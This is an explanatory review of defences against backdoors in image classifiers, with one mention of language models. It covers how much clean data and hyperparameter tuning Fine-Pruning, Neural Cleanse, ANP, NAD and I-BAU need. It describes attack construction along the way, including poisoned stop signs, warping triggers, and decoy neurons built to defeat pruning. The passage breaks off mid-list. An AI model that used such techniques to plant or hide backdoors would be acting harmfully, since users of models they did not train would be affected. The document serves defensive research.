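# Hyperparameter sensitivity and clean-data requirements in backdoor defences

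## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender work with?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, or afterwards by editing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Backdoors are dangerous because many users don't train their own models. Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing time, so these users have an outside company do it or download a model that someone else has trained. Either way, they don't see everything that went into the model.

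Researchers have proposed many ways to remove a backdoor from a finished model. Most require the defender to supply a clean set, meaning examples that the defender trusts to be free of tampering. They also require the defender to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much of the network to cut away or how long to retrain it. Both tasks are harder than they sound because of how a backdoor gets into a model.

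### A sticker on a stop sign

Much of the later work starts from an example in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They took a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To poison its training data, they copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the altered copies together with the original data.

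Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain that when two groups of images show the same thing but carry different labels, the network learns the planted pattern because it has no other way to tell the groups apart.

The backdoored network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When stop signs carried the yellow square, it classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary signs, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% for speed-limit signs and rose slightly for warning signs, but a customer who receives only the backdoored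 network has no clean version to compare it with.

Those two percentages are the standard measures of the field. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label, T for the operation that adds the trigger, and t for the attacker's target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them over a held-out test set:

- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y], the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right;
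- attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[f(T(x)) = t], the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker altered. It can be very small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000 images of faces, a rate below 0.01%, and reached an attack success rate above 90%. Experiments on defences mostly use rates of 1% or 5%.

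### The attacks that recur

Tests of defences often use the same six attacks. BadNets stamps the same visible patch on every poisoned image. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the image, so that each pixel becomes (1 − λ) times the original plus λ times the pattern, with λ small. SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds faint sinusoidal stripes.

The triggers in the other three attacks are harder to describe as a pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly and smoothly with one fixed warp and adds no new content. People asked to pick out the altered images were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for each of the four older attacks in the comparison. The Input-Aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image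 usually fails on another. SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), hides a short text string in each image as invisible noise, which also differs from image to image.

The attacks differ in what the attacker must control. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that runs attacks against defences under common conditions, classes BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA as attacks that need control of only the training data, and WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks that need control of the training itself. WaNet uses this extra control to make the backdoor harder to detect. A network trained only on warped and unwarped images tended to rely on pixel-level artefacts, which an existing defence could find, so Nguyen and Tran also trained it to classify images with other, random warps correctly.

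In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images carry the wrong label, as the stop signs did, and anyone who looks through the training set may notice. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. Of the six, only SIG works this way. The attacker adds stripes to images that already belong to the target class, so that the network learns to associate the stripes with that class. This association is harder to teach because the network can classify those images from their ordinary content. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) offers one remedy, which is to distort the poisoned images just enough to make them difficult to classify while a person would still agree with the label. The trigger then becomes easier to learn than the ordinary content.

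The usual remedy is to poison more images. In a test on handwritten digits, with a faint brightness ramp as the trigger instead of stripes, Barni and colleagues altered 30% of the images of the target digit, or about 3% of the whole training set. The attack succeeded 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the digit. Using a stronger ramp at test time than in training raised this to between 87% and 92%. But a clean-label attacker can alter only images in the target class, which limits the poison to 1% of a dataset with 100 equal classes.

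### When the defender acts, and with what

Before training, the defender has a dataset but no model. The natural defence is to remove examples that don't resemble their neighbours. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), this works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

During training, the defender has the dataset and controls the procedure, so they can watch how the network learns. Anti-backdoor learning, a method described by Wu and colleagues, relies on the observation that networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It flags as suspect any examples whose loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) drops unusually early, then trains the network to forget them.

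After training, the defender has the model's weights and can run the model on any input, inspect it and change it. But the attack has already succeeded, and the training set is often unavailable, so the defender has to use the clean set instead. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed defences in *SoK* and found that nearly 60% belong to this stage. They call access to a clean held-out set a standard assumption in the literature, regardless of what else the defender has. Someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository can only repair it at this stage.

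Finally, the defender can inspect inputs as they arrive at run time. The detector STRIP lays other images over the incoming one and checks whether the prediction changes. It should change for an ordinary input, but a trigger that works on any image tends to keep it fixed. Checks like this need only the model's outputs, so they suit a defender with "black-box" access, who can query the model but cannot inspect its internals ("white-box" access covers everything, including the training data). STRIP still needs a supply of clean images for the overlays.

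### What it means to repair a network

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. In many image networks, that function turns negative values into zero, so a neuron is either active or dormant on any input. In convolutional networks, the most common kind in this research, neurons are grouped into channels. All the neurons in a channel apply the same small filter at different places in the image, so each channel acts roughly as a detector for one kind of feature.

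Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. This suggests repairing the network by pruning, which means setting chosen neurons or channels to zero. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran a backdoored model on clean images, ranked the neurons by average activity, and removed the least active first, because neurons with little activity on clean images may be there for the trigger. They also showed that an attacker can counter this by training the model to use the same neurons for both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

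Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset and with small steps. Defenders fine-tune on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades, but it may survive. Fine-tuning does not correct the weights of a neuron that stays inactive on every clean image, so the part of the network that recognises the trigger can remain unchanged. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network, trained on American traffic signs, and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The original trigger sticker still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

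In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher) by matching its outputs or internal activity on a set of inputs. A defender repairing a model wants the student to learn the useful behaviour without the backdoor, which depends on what the teacher has learned and which inputs are used to train the student. Unlearning reverses training on chosen examples by raising the model's loss on them until it no longer retains what it learned from them. This is straightforward when the defender has the poisoned examples, but a defender who has only the finished model must first make something that resembles them.

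### What the defender cannot measure

A repair has succeeded if clean accuracy stays high and attack success falls to near zero. The defender can measure clean accuracy using a clean set, which provides inputs and their correct labels, but cannot measure attack success, because only the attacker knows T, the operation that adds the trigger. The defender usually does not know the target class either, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

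Clean accuracy is a poor substitute, because attackers take care to preserve it. NIST points out that cruder poisoning, which damages a model on all its inputs, tends to show up in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor that lowered accuracy would show up there too, so the attacker in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) aims for a model as accurate as one trained on clean data, and the backdoored models in that paper were that accurate in every run.

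A defender still can't tell from clean accuracy whether a repair has removed the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried two repairs on a backdoored speech-recognition model. Clean accuracy was 99.0% after fine-tuning alone and 98.8% after pruning followed by fine-tuning. On those figures a defender would choose fine-tuning alone or see little reason to prefer either. But the attack still worked 43.5% of the time after fine-tuning alone, compared with 2% after the combination. The researchers could measure this because they had planted the backdoor themselves.

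Defenders have the same problem when choosing settings. In their pruning experiments, Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, a rule that any defender with clean data could follow. This reduced attack success to 0% on a face-recognition model, 13% on the speech model and 35% on a traffic-sign model (where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker). The three cases look much alike to the defender. A looser rule would probably remove more of the backdoor, since in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* the attack became weaker as the defender accepted a larger loss of clean accuracy. But the defender has to decide how much accuracy to give up without seeing how much the attack weakens.

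One partial way round this is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign clean images to each class in turn, and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. A defender could then measure attack success with the reconstructed patch. However, the accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the patch matches the real trigger, and the method assumes that one pattern works on every image. Li and colleagues designed SSBA to break that assumption, and Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse did not flag their Input-Aware models as backdoored.

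A defender can also choose settings by testing them on a backdoor they plant themselves. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in language models, the defender copies the suspect model, plants a known trigger in some of the copies, and picks the detector settings that catch it best. The defender can then measure a success rate, but only for the planted trigger, and the attacker's may behave differently. *RePAIR* (2026), a defence for models that label every region of an image, uses the same settings for every attack, and its designers did not use measured attack success to choose them. This makes the test fairer, because a real defender would face the same restriction, but it gives that defender no way to check whether the settings suit the backdoor in their model.

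## What do defences use clean data for?

Researchers usually report a defence's need for clean data as a single figure, such as 1% or 5% of the original training set. That figure can cover four different jobs:

- locating the backdoor, which means finding the neurons that carry it, the trigger that activates it or the class it points to;
- erasing it, which means changing the model until the trigger stops working;
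- restoring the clean accuracy that the erasure damaged;
- choosing settings, by measuring clean accuracy under different ones.

Defences need different clean data for different jobs. To see which neurons respond to ordinary images, the defender only runs the images through the model, so they don't need labels. Restoring accuracy means training, which usually needs labels and enough variety that the model doesn't just memorise a few hundred pictures. Choosing settings requires images that weren't used in the repair, because a model can do well on images it has trained on and badly on others. A method that does one job without clean data may still need it for another.

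### Looking for the neurons

Fine-Pruning starts by removing the neurons least active on clean images. In the last convolutional layer, where Liu and colleagues applied it, pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activated, so clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that clean images used, and clean accuracy fell. In their three test models, attack success collapsed after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

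The defender stops pruning at the start of the last phase, when clean accuracy falls. The images used to measure this accuracy should be separate from the rest of the clean data. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024), the defender splits off a validation set before pruning begins.

The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model on the clean set, and the effect depends on the attack. If separate neurons carry the backdoor, pruning has already removed it and fine-tuning restores the lost accuracy. But Liu and colleagues designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker prunes the quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the rest, and then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys, lowering their biases (the constant that each neuron adds to its weighted sum) so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes by activity removes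 the decoys first. On a face-recognition model with this backdoor, pruning did not weaken the attack until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

Fine-tuning on clean images removed the backdoor because the backdoor now shared neurons with the ordinary task. The clean images activated those neurons, so training changed their weights. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut attack success on that model from 99.8% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 97.7%.

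Low activity is only a rule of thumb for spotting a backdoor neuron. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors near 1, searching for the factors that most increased the loss on clean images. With the same limits on the factors, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. In most of those errors, the network predicted the attacker's target class, although no image carried a trigger. Wu and Wang argue that this happens because a backdoor neuron gives almost no output on clean images, but scaling its weights and bias can activate it.

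Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask value and solves this problem:

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

- w and b are the network's weights and biases.
- m is the list of mask values, one per neuron, each between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep).
- ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights, or its bias, by the value for that neuron.
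- L is the average classification loss on the clean set.
- δ and ξ are the disturbances to each neuron's weights and bias, and each must lie between −ε and ε.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts against resistance to the disturbances.

The first term is low when the masked network classifies clean images correctly, and the second is low when it still does so under the worst disturbance that ε allows. If disturbing a neuron does a lot of harm, lowering its mask value reduces the total.

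For each small batch of clean images, the defender takes one step that changes δ and ξ to raise the loss and one that changes m to lower the total. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The pruned neurons keep their biases because removing those too could further reduce clean accuracy.

ANP can work with little data because it has to find only one value per neuron, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 4,810 neurons compared with 11 million weights. Using 500 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and no fine-tuning, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to below 1% on five of six attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average. To choose α, they suggest that the defender tune it against a known attack such as BadNets, which requires a planted backdoor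 as well as clean images, and keep the same value for unknown attacks.

### Looking for the trigger

Other methods start from the input. To find the patch for each class, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, solve this problem:

min over M, P of [ loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |M| ], where x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

Here x is a clean image, f is the victim model and t is the class being tested. P is a pattern of colours as large as the image, and M is a mask that sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each pixel. |M| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. λ controls how heavily the search penalises patch size, and the search adjusts it along the way so that f assigns more than 99% of the clean images to class t once the patch is applied.

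The defender then compares the patches. For most classes, a patch must change a good deal of the image to outweigh the rest of it. The backdoor allows a much smaller patch to work for the target class. Neural Cleanse measures how far each patch's size is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance. It flags a class if the result exceeds 2 and the patch is smaller than the median. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. But on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

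The comparison assumes that most classes are clean. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested Neural Cleanse on a backdoor that shifted every class to the next one, and attack success fell only from 85.0% to 82.9%.

Once the defender has reconstructed a trigger, they can prune the neurons that respond to it, or stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the model on them. In the second case, the clean set helps to erase the backdoor as well as to find it. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the attacker's. On two face-recognition models, Wang and colleagues recovered triggers that were about six and eleven times smaller than the originals and in a different part of the image. These still activated the same backdoor neurons, though less strongly.

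Neural Cleanse completes its search before the repair starts. Zeng and colleagues' method, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), alternates between the two, so that each search runs against the partly repaired model:

min over θ of max over v, with ‖v‖ ≤ C, of H(v, θ), where H(v, θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + v), yᵢ)

- θ stands for the model's weights and f_θ for the model with those weights.
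- xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th clean image and its correct label, and n is the number of clean images.
- v is a perturbation, meaning a pattern of pixel changes that the defender adds to every image.
- ‖v‖ is the size of that pattern (the square root of the sum of its squared values), and C is the largest size allowed.
- L is the classification loss, and H is its average over the clean set.

The inner search finds one pattern that raises the loss on the correct labels as much as possible across all the clean images. A single pattern imitates a trigger that works on any image. The search uses the correct labels because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. The outer step then changes the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite the pattern.

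A change in the weights also changes which pattern does the most damage. If v(θ) is the pattern that the search finds at weights θ, the slope the defender should follow is

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dv/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂v

The first term treats the pattern as fixed, and the second accounts for how the pattern changes with the weights. Under ideal conditions, the first term would be enough if the inner search always found the worst pattern. In practice the search stops early, so Zeng and colleagues also estimate the second term. They use the implicit function theorem, which requires only the final pattern, not the path the search took. When they instead alternated ordinary training with an existing technique for finding such patterns, attack success varied widely across 20 runs.

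With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18% for seven triggers that each targeted one class. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Random guessing among ten classes would pick the target class 10% of the time, so most of these results are close to complete removal. Wu and Wang excluded images of the target class when measuring attack success, so their lower figures aren't directly comparable. The I-BAU results also depend on when the repair stops. Zeng and colleagues reported results from the point where clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the most effective rival defence.

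### Learning from a partly repaired copy

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, didn't try to locate the backdoor. Their method, NAD, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the victim model on the clean set. This copy becomes the teacher, and the victim itself is the student. The student then trains on the same clean images with this loss:

average over (x, y) in D of [ CE(F_S(x), y) + β · Σₗ ‖ Aₗ(T) / ‖Aₗ(T)‖ − Aₗ(S) / ‖Aₗ(S)‖ ‖ ]

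- D is the clean set, x an image in it and y the correct label.
- F_S(x) is the student's prediction, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far it is from the label.
- Aₗ(T) and Aₗ(S) are the attention maps of the teacher and the student after the l-th block of layers, for the image x. To make a map, the defender squares the activity of every channel at each position and adds the squares up.
- ‖·‖ is the length of a map when treated as a list of numbers. Dividing by it means that only the shape of the map counts.
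- Σₗ adds up the differences over the blocks, of which the test network had three.
- β sets how heavily the match with the teacher counts.

An attention map shows where in an image a network responds most strongly. When a backdoored network processes an image containing the trigger, it responds most strongly at the trigger, and NAD is designed to spread that response back over the rest of the image.

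Li and colleagues argue that matching attention maps on clean images gives backdoor neurons some correction, even though the images contain no trigger, because each map combines all the channels. This can hold for neurons that clean images activate weakly, but not for a neuron whose output is exactly zero on every clean image, because the map squares each output and the slope of a square is zero at zero. In an experiment with BadNets, attack success was 3.81% when the student matched attention maps and 98.44% when it matched the raw activity of each channel, which suggests that combining the channels matters.

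With 5% of the training data, NAD cut average attack success over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.36%, so the student can retain less of the backdoor than a fine-tuned model like its teacher. But the student can also learn the teacher's remaining backdoor if it trains for too long. Li and colleagues therefore advise ending training once accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving.

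Defenders can also use clean data to choose β. Li and colleagues used a different β for each attack in their main experiments, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

### The uses side by side

| Method | Locating | Erasing | Restoring accuracy | Choosing settings | Main hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
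| Fine-Pruning | Ranks neurons by activity | Fine-tuning, if the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task | Fine-tuning | When to stop pruning | Layer to prune, accuracy limit, learning rate, length of fine-tuning |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a patch per class | Retraining on stamped images | Same retraining | λ, from the share of images that change class | λ, outlier cut-off, pruning or retraining settings |
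| ANP | Fits the mask | None beyond the mask | No separate step | α, with help from a planted attack | ε, α, pruning threshold, learning rate, number of rounds |
| NAD | None | Matching attention maps | Classification loss | β and when to stop | β, type of attention map, learning rate, length of training, image augmentation |
| I-BAU | Searches for one perturbation | Training on perturbed images | Same training | When to stop | C, numbers of inner and outer steps, two step sizes |

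The columns overlap because one pass of training can serve two purposes. NAD uses the same clean images to weaken the backdoor and to preserve performance on the ordinary task, so a defender can't easily tell how many images each purpose needs.

### Why pruning alone costs accuracy

Training fits each neuron's weights to all the outputs of the previous layer together. When the defender sets a channel to zero, every weighted sum that included it can change. Removing a channel that carried only the backdoor does little harm, because it contributes almost nothing on ordinary images, but few channels are that specialised.

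CLP is a data-free method that needs only the victim model's weights and a threshold. It scores each channel by how strongly it could amplify a change in its input. These scores track the channels' actual response to the trigger well, but Dunnett and colleagues point out that most channels respond to the trigger at least a little and don't form two separate groups. Pruning at any threshold is therefore likely to remove some of the model's ability to do its ordinary task or leave some of the backdoor.

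Further training can recover accuracy lost to pruning by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the removed neurons. The defender needs suitable inputs and their correct outputs to do this. After Fine-Pruning, none of the models that Liu and colleagues tested was more than 0.2 percentage points below its original clean accuracy. One traffic-sign model improved from 84.9% to 87.3%.

ANP does not need this step because it already uses the clean data to choose the neurons carefully. When Wu and Wang fitted the mask without the disturbances, pruning a little over 5% of the neurons still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy then began to fall sharply because the mask had mixed backdoor neurons with useful ones. Locating backdoor neurons more precisely can therefore reduce the need for later training, but both steps use the clean set. A defender who locates the backdoor from the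 weights alone may still need clean data to repair the damage from pruning.

Training on a small clean set can reduce a model's accuracy on clean data. In Wu and Wang's tests, fine-tuning on 500 images with a high learning rate reduced attack success almost as much as ANP did, but also lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points.

### What newer methods change

Much of the later work recombines these parts. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps NAD's teacher and student but also matches the relations between different attention maps, and reports attack success up to 94.85% lower than NAD's. AWM, another method in the survey by Dunnett and colleagues, learns a mask as ANP does but perturbs the images instead of the neurons, because ANP performed poorly with fewer than 100 images.

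In RNP, also in the survey, the defender first raises the loss on clean images until the model can no longer do the ordinary task, then learns a mask that restores its performance. The defender treats the neurons this mask leaves out as suspect and prunes them from the original model. In the survey's own 122,236 experiments on sixteen methods, Dunnett and colleagues found that most newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones.

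Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to make pruning more precise by checking each mask against its opposite. For each channel they learn a keep value g and a sharing value s, both between 0 and 1:

- mask = g + s · (1 − g)
- inverse mask = (1 − g) + s · g

Both masks keep the channel if s is 1, but if s is 0, one mask keeps exactly what the other removes. A penalty on s limits the number of shared channels, but some must be shared for either half to work as a network.

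The defender first uses clean images to fit the masks so that the normal mask preserves the model's predictions and the inverse mask ruins them. For each clean image, the defender then searches for a perturbation that changes the full model's prediction and produces the same new prediction under the inverse mask. The inverse mask has removed channels that the ordinary task needs, so such a perturbation probably works through the backdoor. The defender then adjusts the normal mask until it restores the original predictions on the perturbed images, and repeats the search. Clean data thus helps to locate the backdoor and protect the ordinary task, and the method uses pruning instead of fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues report better results than earlier pruning methods and results competitive with fine-tuning. They also found the method particularly good at returning triggered images to their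 correct class, which attack success doesn't measure, since a triggered image can miss the attacker's target and still get the wrong label.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, move the search for a trigger inside the network. A trigger-activated change is the difference between a neuron's activity on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. Averaged over many images, it shows which neurons matter to the backdoor, but computing it requires the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues estimate it for the layer just before the final classification, using only clean images. For each class k they find the smallest shift sₖ that would move every clean image into that class:

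min over sₖ of ½ · ‖sₖ‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(sₖ + zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

Here zᵢ is the list of activity values that image i produces in that layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class on every shifted image. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably, whereas Neural Cleanse searches through the whole network.

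As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small shift marks the suspected target class. The defender then fine-tunes the model so that clean images keep their correct labels both with and without that class's shift. The defender therefore uses the same clean set to locate the backdoor, erase it and preserve accuracy. The choice of clean images also affects detection, because the shift must work on even the most resistant image. One unusual image in a small clean set could enlarge the target class's shift and make that class harder to spot.

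## How much clean data is needed, and how close must it be to the training data?

Most studies give the defender 5% of the original training set. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) calls this the standard budget, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it because most defences work at that size. A common budget makes defences easier to compare, but it has little to do with how much trustworthy data a real defender can get.

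The same percentage can also give very different numbers of images per class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so 5% is 2,500 images, or 250 per class. Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so 5% is 5,000 images but only 25 per class.

### Smaller budgets

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU and competing defences with 2,500, 500 and 100 clean images on a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a watermark. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of almost 100%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

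| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.4 / 6.5 | 81.4 / 99.6 | 46.8 / 7.1 | 82.2 / 7.0 |
| 500 | 78.2 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 85.7 | 38.5 / 9.1 | 80.1 / 5.2 |
| 100 | 84.1 / 99.9 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 36.1 / 5.8 | 76.9 / 4.0 |

With 100 clean images, or about ten per class, I-BAU still removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by eight points. Neural Cleanse barely changed the model and left the backdoor in place. NAD removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy collapsed. It also did badly with 2,500 images, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason. Zeng and colleagues found NAD very sensitive to the attack and to how the defender augments the images (for example, by flipping or cropping them). A defender would notice NAD's failure immediately from the drop in accuracy, but could mistake Neural Cleanse's failure for success because the model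 still performed well on clean images.

This was one attack on one model, and I-BAU did much worse in a later test with more data. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) gave each defence 1% of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10) and ran it against twelve attacks. I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 10.44 points on average and left attack success at 50.33%. The two tests used different networks and poisoning rates, and the later one used BackdoorBench's code for I-BAU, so the amount of data is only one possible cause of the gap.

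Min and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, ULRL. It first trains the victim model to do badly on the clean images and looks for neurons in the final layer whose weights change unusually. It then restores the model, resets those neurons to random weights, and fine-tunes the whole network while pushing their weights away from the old values. ULRL left average attack success at 1.23% and raised clean accuracy by 0.66 points, with most of that gain coming from a few victim models that started below 85%. Min and colleagues chose ULRL's learning rate and the strength of the push on the weights separately for different datasets and networks, which may have helped it.

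Dunnett and colleagues instead gave the methods in their survey a fixed number of clean images per class (2, 10 or 100) and repeated each test with ten random draws. On CIFAR-10, these amounts are 0.04%, 0.2% and 2% of the training set, all below the usual 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, they are 0.4%, 2% and 20%.

Fine-tuning methods lost much more clean accuracy as the clean dataset shrank, while most pruning methods stayed fairly steady. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so it can fit twenty images perfectly while making the model less accurate on all other images.

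ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to disturbance, kept its clean accuracy when it had little clean data, but the median attack success rate rose. Choosing hyperparameters makes the shortage worse, because with two images per class, holding one back for validation leaves only one for the repair.

A better method can matter more than a bigger clean set. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. A backdoor can make the detector misname or miss an object that has the trigger. The defence alters the pixels inside one object's box until the detector misnames or misses the object, then trains the detector to detect and name it correctly despite the changes.

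The new defence was tested with clean data equal to about 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of the training data. This ranged from about 500 images down to 125 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from about 100 down to 25 on MTSD, a set of traffic-sign images. When the clean data was cut from 5% to 1.25%, median attack success rose from 16.3% to 26.9% on Pascal VOC and from 3.7% to 10.8% on MTSD, and results varied more between runs. But even with the full 5%, the best of the methods borrowed from image classification left attack success at 94.5% on Pascal VOC and 65.3% on MTSD. The new defence reduced the detectors' score on clean images by up to a tenth of its original value.

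*Universal Backdoor Attacks* found that fine-tuning needed 512,466 clean images, about 40% of the training data in the ImageNet photograph collection, to remove a backdoor without losing more than 2% accuracy.

### More images or more training?

A larger clean set usually also means more training, because most defences pass over the set a fixed number of times. With batches of 100 images, one pass over 500 images updates the weights five times, and one pass over 50,000 updates them 500 times.

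Xu and colleagues show how much this can affect published results. They applied the same defences at seven budgets to ten unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models and ten poisoned models trained in the same way. Any accuracy the unpoisoned models lost can't have resulted from removing a backdoor. The table shows their loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the number of poisoned models in which fine-tuning reduced attack success to 5% or less.

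| Clean-data budget | Cost of fine-pruning | Cost of fine-tuning | Backdoors removed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning always removed the same 30% share, so the pruning did similar damage regardless of the amount of clean data, and the later training repaired more of it when there was more data. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor in almost every poisoned model, even with 1% of the data. Fine-tuning starts with an undamaged model. With 1% of the data, it did little damage because it barely changed the model, and it never removed the backdoor. The damage from fine-tuning peaked at around 10% and disappeared when the defender had the whole training set.

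In the five defence papers that Xu and colleagues audited, the reported accuracy losses ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, excluding cases where accuracy rose. Changing only the amount of clean data varied the loss from fine-pruning across nearly all of that range, on models with no backdoor. Accuracy losses from different papers therefore can't be compared unless each paper reports how much clean data the defence used.

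Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the amount of training, not to the data. But the sweep changed both together, so it can't separate their effects, and another of their results suggests otherwise. At the 5% budget, six fine-tuning and fine-pruning configurations lowered the performance of never-poisoned models by an average of 2.49 points. A schedule with ten times as many passes, at a learning rate of 0.01, reduced that average only to 2.24 points. More passes over a few images may not be a good substitute for more images.

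A better experiment would hold the number of updates fixed and change only the number of examples. Xu and colleagues did this once, training a language model with 7 billion parameters for 250 updates on clean pools of 250 to 4,000 examples. The never-poisoned model lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with no trend as the pool grew. But they used a single pair of models and the training was unstable, so they conclude that the results reflect that instability rather than the number of clean examples.

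### Images from somewhere else

All these budgets assume that the clean images come from the same source as the training data. Wei and colleagues kept the size at 5% and changed the source. They held back 5% of each training set, trained the victim models on the rest with a 10% poisoning rate, and then compared five kinds of clean set:

- seen images, which are unpoisoned images that the victim model trained on;
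- reserved images, which are the 5% they had held back;
- brightness-shifted images, with changes of brightness that the model had not met in training;
- synthetic images, from generators trained separately from the victim model;
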